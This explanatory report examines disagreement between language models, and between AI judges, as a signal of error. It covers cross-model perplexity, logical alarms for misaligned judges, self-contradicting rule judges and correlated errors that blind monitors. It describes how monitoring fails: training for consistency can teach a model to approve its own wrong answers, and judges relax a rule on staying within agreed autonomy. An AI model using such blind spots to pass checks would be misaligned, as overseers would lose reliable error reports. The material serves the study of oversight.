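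Disagreement would be a less useful warning signal if it were measured only after the agents had discussed their answers. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines "disagreement collapse" as a debate that starts with at least one correct agent but does not end with all of them correct. The rate reached 86% for pairs of Llama agents, but it combines debates in which every agent ended up wrong with those in which the agents still disagreed. Continued disagreement is better for monitoring because it can still trigger a warning.

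After each round, ExComm produces a report of the conflicts it finds and acts on them without alerting anyone. An operator could save these reports and ask a person to review any answer that depends on a conflict the tools could not settle.

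## Using a second model's surprise to flag wrong answers

ExComm's agents each have to work on a problem before software can compare their beliefs. It takes less computation to have one model write the answer and a second model only read it. If the second model gives the answer's words a low probability (high surprise), the answer is more likely to be wrong.

### Why a model's own confidence is not enough

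At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The more widely it spreads the probability, the less certain it is. Entropy measures this spread and is zero when a single token has all the probability.

Entropy can show that a model is unsure, but it misses confident errors. Suppose someone asks when the United States entered the Second World War, and a model gives "1942" a probability of 0.97. Its entropy is as low as if it had given 0.97 to the correct year, 1941. As *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) explains, a model that always picks its most likely token is by definition most confident in whatever it picked.

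Asking the model how confident it is may not help either. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the small model that Apple lets developers build into apps. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and was slightly worse than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47). About 68% of its answers were confident and wrong. A classifier that used 15 visible features of each answer, such as length and hedging, reached an AUROC of only 0.55.

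Larger models can have the same weakness. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions containing words whose intended meaning the model had not been given. Its stated confidence and the variation among ten of its answers each had an AUROC of about 0.62.

Sampling several answers did work better on Apple's model, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematics. But it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that variation between answers had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on unstable errors and only 0.34 to 0.55 on stable ones. The researchers acknowledge that this contrast is partly circular, because they sorted the errors using a closely related measure.

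### How to measure surprise

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give a second model the question and the first model's answer. The second model writes nothing. It processes the text once, and software records the probability it gave to each token of the answer. The cross-model perplexity is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t is the second model's probability for token t, given the question and the earlier tokens. This equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities.

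Suppose an answer has two tokens. If the second model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the perplexity is 1/√0.72, or about 1.18. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 1/√0.01, or 10. A model choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step would also have a perplexity of 10.

The same pass also gives the cross-model entropy,

CME = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_w q_t(w) log q_t(w),

where q_t(w) is the second model's probability for any possible token w at position t. This measures how uncertain the second model is, whichever token the first model chose.

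Perplexity and entropy can differ greatly. Suppose a year is one token and the second model gives the answer "1942" a probability of 0.02, so the perplexity is 50. If the other 0.98 goes to "1941", the entropy is only 0.1 nats, and the second model strongly favors a different answer. If it instead gives 0.02 to each of fifty years, the entropy is 3.9 nats, and the model favors none of them. High entropy is therefore not a disagreement under the definition used here, though it may be a sign that the question is hard.

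This check takes little compute because the second model can process a finished answer in one pass, whereas writing an answer takes a separate pass for every token. It requires no training and no known correct answers to compare against. The operator needs the second model's probabilities but only the first model's text, so the first model can be a commercial one whose internals are secret.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used the open model LLaMA to score passages written by GPT-3, although Gorbett and Jana later wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied a second model's token probabilities to another model's answer before. LLaMA's token probabilities were barely better than guessing at finding false sentences, and much worse than GPT-3's own. LLaMA's entropy did better than its token probabilities. Manakul and colleagues suggested that even common words can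 get a low probability when two models write in different styles.

Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, also used a second model's token probabilities, but as inputs to classifiers trained on labelled examples. Gorbett and Jana's version needs no such training. Most of their tests use very short answers, which can vary less in style.

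In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) had Llama 2 answer the same questions as GPT-4 and used its confidence in its own answers to rate GPT-4's. These ratings predicted whether GPT-4 was right better than GPT-4's stated confidence did, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. But the ratings measure difficulty rather than disagreement, so GPT-4's answer still got a high rating when Llama 2 was confident of a different one.

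### A clear gain on multiple-choice questions

Gorbett and Jana tested seven small open models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They used up to 2,000 questions from each of three sources: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TriviaQA (trivia questions, asked with and without a supporting passage) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For each test, they formed 14 or 15 pairs of models in which the second model was at least as accurate as the first. The table gives the average AUROC.

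| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.595 | 0.732 | 0.779 | 0.584 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.727 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.625 | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.621 |

The second model's perplexity was much more informative on MMLU and slightly more informative on GSM8K. On TriviaQA without a passage, the first model's own entropy was the best of the three signals. The abstract's claim that both cross-model signals beat the model's own uncertainty across the benchmarks is therefore too favourable.

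Gorbett and Jana also compared perplexity with other checks, using only pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points.

| Check | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Ask the second model if the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Let the second model answer, and compare | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
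| Sample ten answers from the first model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Having the second model answer the question itself worked better than perplexity on every test, and far better in mathematics. It also takes more compute in mathematics, because a worked solution can be up to 256 tokens long and each token needs another pass through the model. On MMLU the answer is a single letter, so generating it takes about as much compute as measuring perplexity. Perplexity's main advantage on such questions is that it gives a score with an adjustable threshold, while comparing two letters shows only whether they match.

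Once an operator has paid for a better model's answer, it usually makes more sense to use that answer than to treat it as a check. On GSM8K, the strongest second model was right 90% of the time. Having the better model read the cheap model's answers is more useful when the operator wants the cheap model to handle most questions and the better model to answer only the suspicious ones.

Gorbett and Jana also tested this, averaging the results over every possible share of questions sent to the better model. On MMLU, choosing questions by perplexity recovered 80% of the difference in accuracy between the two models, while choosing by the first model's entropy recovered 55%. They state that random choice would score zero, but by their own formula it would recover 50%, so the first model's entropy was barely better than random choice.

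### When right answers were more surprising than wrong ones

Perplexity failed badly when a Qwen model checked a Mistral model of similar size on TriviaQA with passages. Its AUROC was 0.42, so Qwen's perplexity tended to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 64% and 65%, and Gorbett and Jana conclude that Qwen shared Mistral's failures.

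Shared errors are probably not the whole explanation, because they make wrong answers less surprising without making right answers more surprising. Perplexity also did poorly (AUROC 0.47) when Qwen checked OLMo on the same questions, although Qwen was 13 points more accurate. Comparing the two models' answers reached 0.85, so they often disagreed when OLMo was wrong, but Qwen's perplexity didn't reflect this. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers, with no second model involved, had an AUROC of just 0.30.

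The wording of the answers may be a better explanation. A token's probability depends on how common a wording is as well as whether it is correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of a question about what people call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, but a model will give the medical term a much lower probability because people use it less often.

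They correct for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer:

score = log p(answer, when asked for a correct one) − log p(answer, when asked for an incorrect one).

Suppose a model asked for a correct answer gives "myocardial infarction" and "indigestion" a probability of 0.03 each. When asked for an incorrect answer, it gives them 0.001 and 0.06. The corrected score is the natural log of the first probability divided by the second, which is 3.4 for "myocardial infarction" and −0.7 for "indigestion". Rodriguez and colleagues use this score to train a single model. It might also reduce false alarms when one model checks another's answers, but it would require a second pass.

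### A different model or a stronger one

On MMLU, the difference in accuracy between the two models barely correlated with how well perplexity worked (0.12). On TriviaQA the correlation was 0.63, and the AUROC averaged 0.78 for pairs with a large difference and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. Gorbett and Jana infer that a same-size model from another family is enough for multiple-choice questions, because it makes different confident errors, but that for open questions the second model needs facts the first one lacks.

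Their results are fairly good evidence that the second model need not be much stronger than the first on MMLU. The evidence that using a different model family helps is weaker. The best result, 0.896, came from Qwen checking OLMo, a model from another family. But when the first model was a small Llama, a larger Llama detected its errors better than Qwen did (0.817 against 0.786), even though Qwen was more accurate than the larger Llama.

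Other studies give better support for not letting a model check itself. In *PROVE* (2026), where models answered questions about medical images, every model was worst at verifying its own answers. The strongest verifier, GPT-5.4, was also the best model overall, so strength mattered too. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that choosing among a model's candidate answers by their agreement with models from other families worked better than asking the model itself, on all seven benchmarks.

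Gorbett and Jana did not test a second model that was less accurate than the first. Their results therefore don't show whether a small, cheap model could check the best available model, the case where such a check would be most valuable.

### One model in two roles

An earlier line of research looks for contradictions within a single model. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They used the term "generator-validator consistency" for agreement between the answers a model generates and its judgments of those answers.

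To measure consistency, the researchers asked a model for an answer and then asked it to judge that answer. A model that approved everything would score 100%, so in some tasks they randomly asked for a wrong answer instead. In others, they showed the model two options in random order. Guessing would then score 50%. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time.

Li and colleagues next trained the model Alpaca-30B on its own consistent pairs of responses. This raised its consistency from 60% to 93% and improved its answers without any labelled data. *RankAlign* (2025) refined the measure by comparing the model's scores in both roles across a whole set of candidate answers. Its training method reduced the gap between the roles by 31.8% on average. Rodriguez and colleagues added the correction for common wordings.

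The problem has persisted as models have improved. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, found that the gap between answering and judging widened with capability, though the trend was noisy. Models that were better at answering were not always better at judging.

Training a model for consistency can weaken the warning, much as penalising disagreement does in an ensemble of reward models. The model can become more consistent by learning to rate its own wrong answers as correct. RankAlign carries this risk because it adjusts the model's judgements to match its answers. Rodriguez and colleagues instead adjust the answers to match the judgements, which seems safer where the model judges better than it answers.

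### Why most alarms are false

The usefulness of an AUROC of 0.73 depends on how common errors are. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and 500 of them (5%) are wrong. If the operator sets the threshold so that 20% of the 9,500 right answers trigger an alarm, there will be 1,900 false alarms.

To estimate how many errors the alarm catches, assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves with the same spread, if necessary after rescaling the scores. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

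d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For an AUROC of 0.73, d is 0.87. The threshold that 20% of right answers exceed lies 0.84 standard deviations above their average. This is just below the average for wrong answers, so about 51% of wrong answers exceed it, giving 255 true alarms. The first model's own entropy, at 0.595, would catch only about 150 errors with the same number of false alarms.

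| Right answers flagged | Errors caught (of 500) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | 95 | 28% |
| 5% | 109 | 475 | 19% |
| 20% | 255 | 1,900 | 12% |
| 50% | 403 | 4,750 | 8% |

In every row, most alarms are false. To catch half the errors with only half the alarms false, the signal would need an AUROC of about 0.92. These figures depend on the normal curves. Perplexity sometimes rises enormously on errors that the second model does not share, so a strict threshold might do better in practice than the top row suggests.

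Benchmarks can hide this problem because models get many of the questions wrong. The first models answered only 24% to 62% of MMLU questions correctly. If half of the 10,000 answers were wrong, the 20% setting would give 2,550 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so 72% of the alarms would be true, even though the AUROC would be the same.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in 100 is an attack, 48% of the defence's interventions are justified, but this falls to 8% if one in 1,000 is.

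The share of alarms that are false therefore grows as models improve, unless the signal improves too. If 1% of the answers were wrong, the same alarm would catch 51 errors and raise 1,980 false alarms. Reviewers who find one error in every 40 alarms may stop looking carefully, as Uber's operator did while monitoring a car that seldom failed.

### Screening answers before a costlier check

Even if only one alarm in eight is true, the alarms can help in choosing which answers to check more carefully. The 20% setting flags 2,155 answers, of which 255 are wrong. Checking that many answers at random would find about 108 errors.

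Whether screening is worthwhile depends on the price of the next check. At GPT-6 Astra's price in Do Rosario and Atef's test, checking all 10,000 answers would cost $89, and checking only the flagged ones would cost $19. Few companies should leave 245 errors unchecked to save $70. Screening is much easier to justify if a person does the checking at $2 an answer, because checking everything would then cost $20,000 and checking the flagged answers $4,310.

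A lower threshold would let fewer errors through, but with an AUROC of 0.73, it would also flag many more correct answers. To catch 95% of the errors, the screen would have to flag about 7,900 of the 10,000 answers, which would save only a fifth of the cost.

A stronger first check can do much better. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained to find invented claims in scientific peer reviews. It flagged 272 of 1,161 genuine reviews, including all 20 in which experts had found such claims. Its false alarm rate was 22.1%, close to the rate in the example above. Because only 20 reviews had known errors, its true detection rate could be somewhat below 100%. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20, with a false alarm rate of 0.3%.

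Some earlier systems consulted a second model only when the first seemed unsure. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, show that this can miss wrong answers a second model would help flag. They sampled answers from models made by different developers and compared the meanings. Even among the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers varied least, where a system that trusted consistent answers would not have consulted a second model, the models disagreed more when the answer was wrong.

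Adding disagreement between models raised the AUROC for GPT-4o from 0.59 to 0.70 on a set of short factual questions. As with perplexity, the method works best when a question has one right answer, because two good summaries of the same article can differ without either being wrong.

As with the robotaxis, the right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. If a review costs $2 and catching an error saves $40, it pays to review any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

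Gorbett and Jana suggest that operators can use perplexity to withhold doubtful answers without labelled data or a calibrated threshold. Operators can rank answers without labels, but they need labels to estimate how many alarms will be false. A perplexity of 10 looks high in the two-token example, but the average for one pair of models on TriviaQA was 97 even when both models were right. An operator could flag as many answers as reviewers have time to check. But to learn how many errors get through, people also have to grade a random sample of the unflagged answers.

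## Disagreeing judges: what can be proved without knowing the right answer

A contradiction between two judges is firmer evidence of error than a surprising answer, because at least one of the judges must be wrong. A surprising answer may be correct, so operators have to grade some answers before they know how far to trust an alarm based on surprise. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the reasoning about contradictions from single answers to whole tests. Its alarm uses only the judges' verdicts, and when it goes off, at least one judge is certain to be less accurate than the operator requires.

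Companies use language models as judges because people lack the time or expertise to grade every answer. But someone has to check the judges, and whoever checks them may need checking too. Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene estimated doctors' error rates without knowing the correct diagnoses. Their estimates assume the doctors' errors are independent. The alarm doesn't require that assumption, but it proves much less.

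### Trying every answer key

An answer key lists the correct verdict for every item in a test. The operator sets a required accuracy for each possible verdict. Software then checks every possible key to see whether all the judges could have met these requirements if that key were the true one. If no key allows this, at least one judge has failed to meet them, because the true key is among those checked.

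Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, worked this out for tests with two labels. Suppose two judges mark the same 100 chatbot answers as good or bad. The operator requires each judge to be right about more than half of the good answers and more than half of the bad ones. Judge 1 marks 80 answers as good, and judge 2 marks 30 as good.

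If 60 or more answers are good, judge 2 recognised at most 30 of them, which is not more than half. If 59 or fewer are good, at least 41 are bad, and judge 1 recognised fewer than half of those because it failed only 20 answers. So at least one judge misses the requirement whatever the right answers are. The software has to check only 101 cases, rather than all 2¹⁰⁰ keys, because only the number of good answers matters here.

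The alarm is not very sensitive when the requirement is this low. If judge 2 had passed 31 answers, both judges could still have met the requirement under an answer key with 61 good answers and 39 bad ones. To set off the alarm, the judges' totals must differ by half of all the answers with a 50% requirement, but only by a tenth with a 90% requirement.

Two judges can also conflict when their totals match. Out of 100 answers, each might pass 50 but never the same one. Exactly one judge is then right about each answer, so they cannot both be right more than half the time. To detect this, the software has to compare the verdicts answer by answer, which takes a longer calculation.

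### Two graders and 25 comparisons

Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates the alarm on MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark in which graders compare two chatbots' answers and vote for answer a, answer b or a tie. His two graders were GPT-4 and the combined vote of the benchmark's authors. He used 25 comparisons that both had graded and on which at least two human experts had also voted.

| | GPT-4 votes a | GPT-4 votes b | GPT-4 votes tie | Total |
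|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors vote a | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Authors vote b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Authors vote tie | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 18 | 3 | 25 |

The counts come from the 2025 paper, whose tables swap the two graders' names, though this does not affect the proof. The text and the item-by-item list in Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), published a month later, show the correct names.

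Suppose the operator requires both graders to be right on more than two thirds of the comparisons with each true label. The vote totals then limit how many errors each grader can make:

- GPT-4 voted for a only 4 times. If there were 6 true a's, it could be right on no more than 4 of them, which is exactly two thirds and so not enough. There can be at most 5 true a's, and GPT-4 can be wrong on at most one.
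- GPT-4 voted for a tie 3 times. By the same reasoning, there can be at most 4 true ties, and GPT-4 can be wrong on at most one.
- The authors voted for b 10 times. There can be at most 14 true b's, and the authors can be wrong on at most four.

On eight comparisons, GPT-4 voted for b and the authors did not. The authors are wrong on those where the true label is b, which can happen at most four times, and GPT-4 is wrong on the rest, which can happen at most twice. These limits account for only six of the eight comparisons, so no answer key satisfies the requirement and the alarm goes off. The totals alone give the same result, since a key that met the requirement could have at most 5 + 14 + 4 = 23 entries and the test has 25.

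Counting disagreements alone proves less. The graders differ on nine comparisons, so one of them must be wrong on at least five, but the count does not show that either is weak on a particular label.

The alarm does not identify which grader failed, but it narrows the check to the eight disputed comparisons. A trusted person could grade those eight and leave the other 17 unchecked. At least five b's would prove that the authors had failed, and at least three a's and ties in total would prove that GPT-4 had. The person would find at least one of these results, and possibly both.

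### The published threshold is wrong

In his first 2025 paper, Corrada-Emmanuel states that these votes set off the alarm even if each grader only has to be right on more than 50% of each label. In the second, he states that any requirement above 46% is enough. Both claims are wrong, because the following key satisfies a 50% requirement.

| True label | Comparisons with this label | Authors right | GPT-4 right |
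|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 where both voted a, 2 where only the authors did, 1 where only GPT-4 did | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| b | 10 where both voted b, 5 where the authors voted tie and GPT-4 voted b | 10 of 15 (67%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Tie | 3 where both voted tie, 1 where the authors voted tie and GPT-4 voted b | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The key uses all 25 comparisons, and both graders score at least two thirds on every label, so the alarm stays silent until the requirement exceeds two thirds. The item-by-item list in the second paper gives GPT-4 slightly different totals (5 votes for a, 18 for b and 2 for a tie), but those votes also allow a key that puts both graders above 50%.

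This does not undermine the logic of the alarm, but it makes the demonstration less impressive. Judged by the human experts' votes, both graders did fail the 50% requirement, and an alarm set at 50% would have missed both failures. The authors were right on only 25% of the comparisons where the experts preferred a, and GPT-4 was right on only 14% of those the experts considered ties.

### When there may be no right answer

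The alarm never goes off falsely if a true answer key exists. Whether MT-Bench has one is debatable, because human experts agreed with each other only about 80% of the time. When two answers are good in different ways, there may be no correct verdict. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating a doubtful key as one more grader. If the alarm goes off only after the key is added to the comparison, either the key or the judges may be wrong.

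Even with a correct answer key, the alarm proves only that a judge did badly on one test. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of ties in the long run, and a test contains three. The judge has about a 10% chance of missing at least two and so failing a 50% requirement. An operator who replaced a judge after one alarm on a small test might be discarding a good one.

Agreement never sets off the alarm, so it would not catch judges that all inflate the scores of models similar to themselves.

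Corrada-Emmanuel compares the alarm to a smoke detector, which shows neither the cause of a fire nor how to put it out. He acknowledges that his example does not show that the alarm makes AI systems safer. He measured the disagreement in the MT-Bench case only as a demonstration on old verdicts, so there was no decision to change. The calculation takes little computing, though, and a company that already runs two judges on the same answers has all the data it needs.

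### Judges that contradict themselves

An operator can run a similar check with only one judge by asking it the same question in two ways. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models this way on 500 conversations between users and chatbots, using 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Each judge saw the rules one at a time and decided whether a conversation broke each one, then decided whether it broke the ruleset as a whole.

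If breaking any rule counts as breaking the ruleset, the verdicts should satisfy

whole-ruleset verdict = highest single-rule verdict,

where "yes, it breaks the rule" counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. They often didn't. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw that rule alone. When it saw all the rules together, it found no violation.

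With two rules, the judges contradicted themselves on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations. With all 57, they did so on 40% to 80%. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, the rate was 70.9% in a later test. At most one of two conflicting verdicts can be right, so at least one of Gemma's two ways of judging must have been wrong on 35% or more of the conversations in that test. The proof doesn't require knowing the right verdicts, but it assumes that breaking one rule breaks the whole set.

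The contradictions alone do not show which way of judging is better. Liao and colleagues found that judges were almost always more lenient when they saw the rules together, including on some of the most important rules, such as one on staying within an agreed scope of autonomy. Leniency may be a mistake on those rules, but it may be sensible on a rule like "Be creative", which hardly matters in a medical conversation.

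Some of the increase with more rules could also come from false reports by the judges that see one rule at a time. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of its single-rule verdicts, and these errors are independent, then checking 57 rules will lead it to report at least one violation in 44% of harmless conversations. But random errors would not explain why the judges apply the same rule more leniently when they see it with other rules, so the other rules do affect their verdicts.

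A monitor that read only the whole-ruleset response would miss nearly all of this. When Liao and colleagues made the judges list a verdict on every rule before giving the overall verdict, the two almost always matched. The conflict appeared only when the researchers asked about each rule in a separate request. This ruleset would require 57 extra requests per conversation, so a company would probably run the check on a sample.

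### Training a judge to be consistent

Requiring judges to write a verdict on each rule, instead of simply asking them for a verdict, made three of the six judges more consistent and two less consistent.

Training worked better. Liao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma when its whole-ruleset verdict matched the one implied by its original single-rule verdicts. On conversations it had not seen in training, Gemma then contradicted itself 37.5% of the time, down from 70.9%. Training changed 36.4% of its whole-ruleset verdicts but only 3.7% of its single-rule verdicts, so Gemma had mostly learned to judge the ruleset the way it already judged separate rules. It also reasoned longer, using about 2,200 tokens per ruleset instead of 1,600.

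This makes the judge more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Liao and colleagues note that they could have trained the single-rule verdicts to match the whole-ruleset ones instead. They had no correct verdicts to check either set against. If the single-rule verdicts are too strict, the trained judge will be too strict in both settings, and the contradiction that might have revealed the error will be gone. Training a model to agree with itself as generator and validator carries the same risk.

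Rewriting the rules may be safer because people can read the result. Liao and colleagues also had Gemma revise the ruleset to make it less ambiguous. The two best revisions, which added explicit priorities and exemptions, removed the contradiction in 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations and introduced a new one in 4.0%. An explicit priority lets the people responsible for the rules decide which rule takes precedence, rather than leaving the judge to make an undisclosed choice.

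### How often judges agree with experts

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires an answer key, which for difficult questions has to come from experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Companies that want to automate such research would need judges with this ability.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, scored it alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal as that researcher an estimated 77% of the time.

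The best of the 19 models tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. The others ranged from about 41% upwards, and none was clearly better than guessing. Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill, because with only 92 pairs, the best of 19 models guessing independently would reach 60% roughly half the time. Baig and colleagues also found that its score rose from 48% to 60% as they let it reason for longer, which is better evidence of skill.

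The 77% is uncertain too. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. For the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, agreement was 83%. These figures also come from unusually clear cases. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Unlike agreement among debating agents, this was measured between researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, so one researcher giving in to another can't explain it.

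Some of the disagreements came from mistakes that discussion could correct, such as one researcher misreading the proposal (17% of cases). In another 21%, the researchers weighted qualities such as importance and novelty differently. Those cases may have no correct answer key, so an alarm that depends on one would not prove that anyone had made a mistake.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had enough time or resources to judge well. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable if the test is taken to measure models at their best. But companies often run judges cheaply, so the result may still be a fair guide to how judges perform in practice.

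TASTE also provides some evidence that self-contradiction can reveal a weak judge. When Baig and colleagues showed models the same two proposals in the opposite order, the models' stated probabilities shifted by up to 25 percentage points. Models that shifted more tended to score lower against the researchers' judgments. An operator can run this test without an answer key, but must ask each question twice.

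Two judges guessing independently on TASTE would disagree on about 46 of the 92 pairs. At least one would then be wrong on 23 or more, so its accuracy could be at most 75%. This is just enough to prove, without consulting the researchers, that one of the judges falls short of their 77%. But judges can share a bias. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Two judges with this bias would disagree less often, and the proof could fail.

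## Shared errors: when all the parts agree and are wrong

Comparing judges cannot expose a mistake that they share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistake. They used many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions, taken from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong answer.

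| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer (average pair) | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four.

When two models both get a question wrong, comparing their answers exposes the error only if the answers differ. On HELM, this would expose about 40% of a typical pair's joint errors, compared with the 67% expected if the models chose among the wrong answers at random. For some pairs it would expose almost none. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

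Adding more models does not solve the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

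### Which models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each characteristic of a pair of models relates to its agreement on wrong answers, with the other characteristics held fixed. On Hugging Face, pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and pairs built on the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On HELM, the difference for pairs from the same company was only 2.2 points, and the researchers had no consistent data on architecture.

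Accuracy mattered more on HELM. For two models from different companies, the estimated agreement was

0.602 + 0.055a₁ + 0.054a₂ + 0.026a₁a₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Two average models would give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models one standard deviation above average, the figure rises to 74%, and for two that far below average, it falls to 52%. The same pattern held on Hugging Face, but it was weaker.

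This does not prove that better models reason more alike. An accurate model's errors are mostly on hard questions, and a hard question may have one especially plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally plausible.

When models agree on an answer marked wrong, the answer key is sometimes at fault. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 test questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. Six of those questions had a wrong key or more than one correct option. Such questions are too rare to explain most shared errors, but when nearly all the models choose the same answer and the key differs, there is good reason to check the key.

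### How shared errors inflate a judge's scores

Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of using one model's answers as the key for grading others. Suppose this judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, and it grades a weaker model that is right on 60 and a stronger one that is right on 90.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 75 |
| Only the graded model right | 5 | 15 |
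| Only the judge right | 25 | 5 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 64% | 78% |

The judge gives the weaker model credit for nine wrong answers that match its own and marks it wrong on five questions it got right, so the weaker model's score is four points too high. If the judge and the weaker model had picked their wrong answers at random, they would have matched on only five of the 15 questions they both got wrong, and the score would have been correct. The stronger model loses 15 points on questions that it got right and the judge got wrong, and gains only three from wrong answers that match the judge's.

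On HELM, the judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers.

A panel of judges may contain much less independent evidence than its size suggests. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

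n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine, which makes the panel worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

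### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams independently write their own program from the same specification. The programs run in parallel, and the system usually uses the output most of them agree on.

Some early systems used disagreement as an alarm. The Airbus A310 had two programs for controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control traffic around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. Both systems had a safe response to an alarm, but neither could detect an error that its two programs shared.

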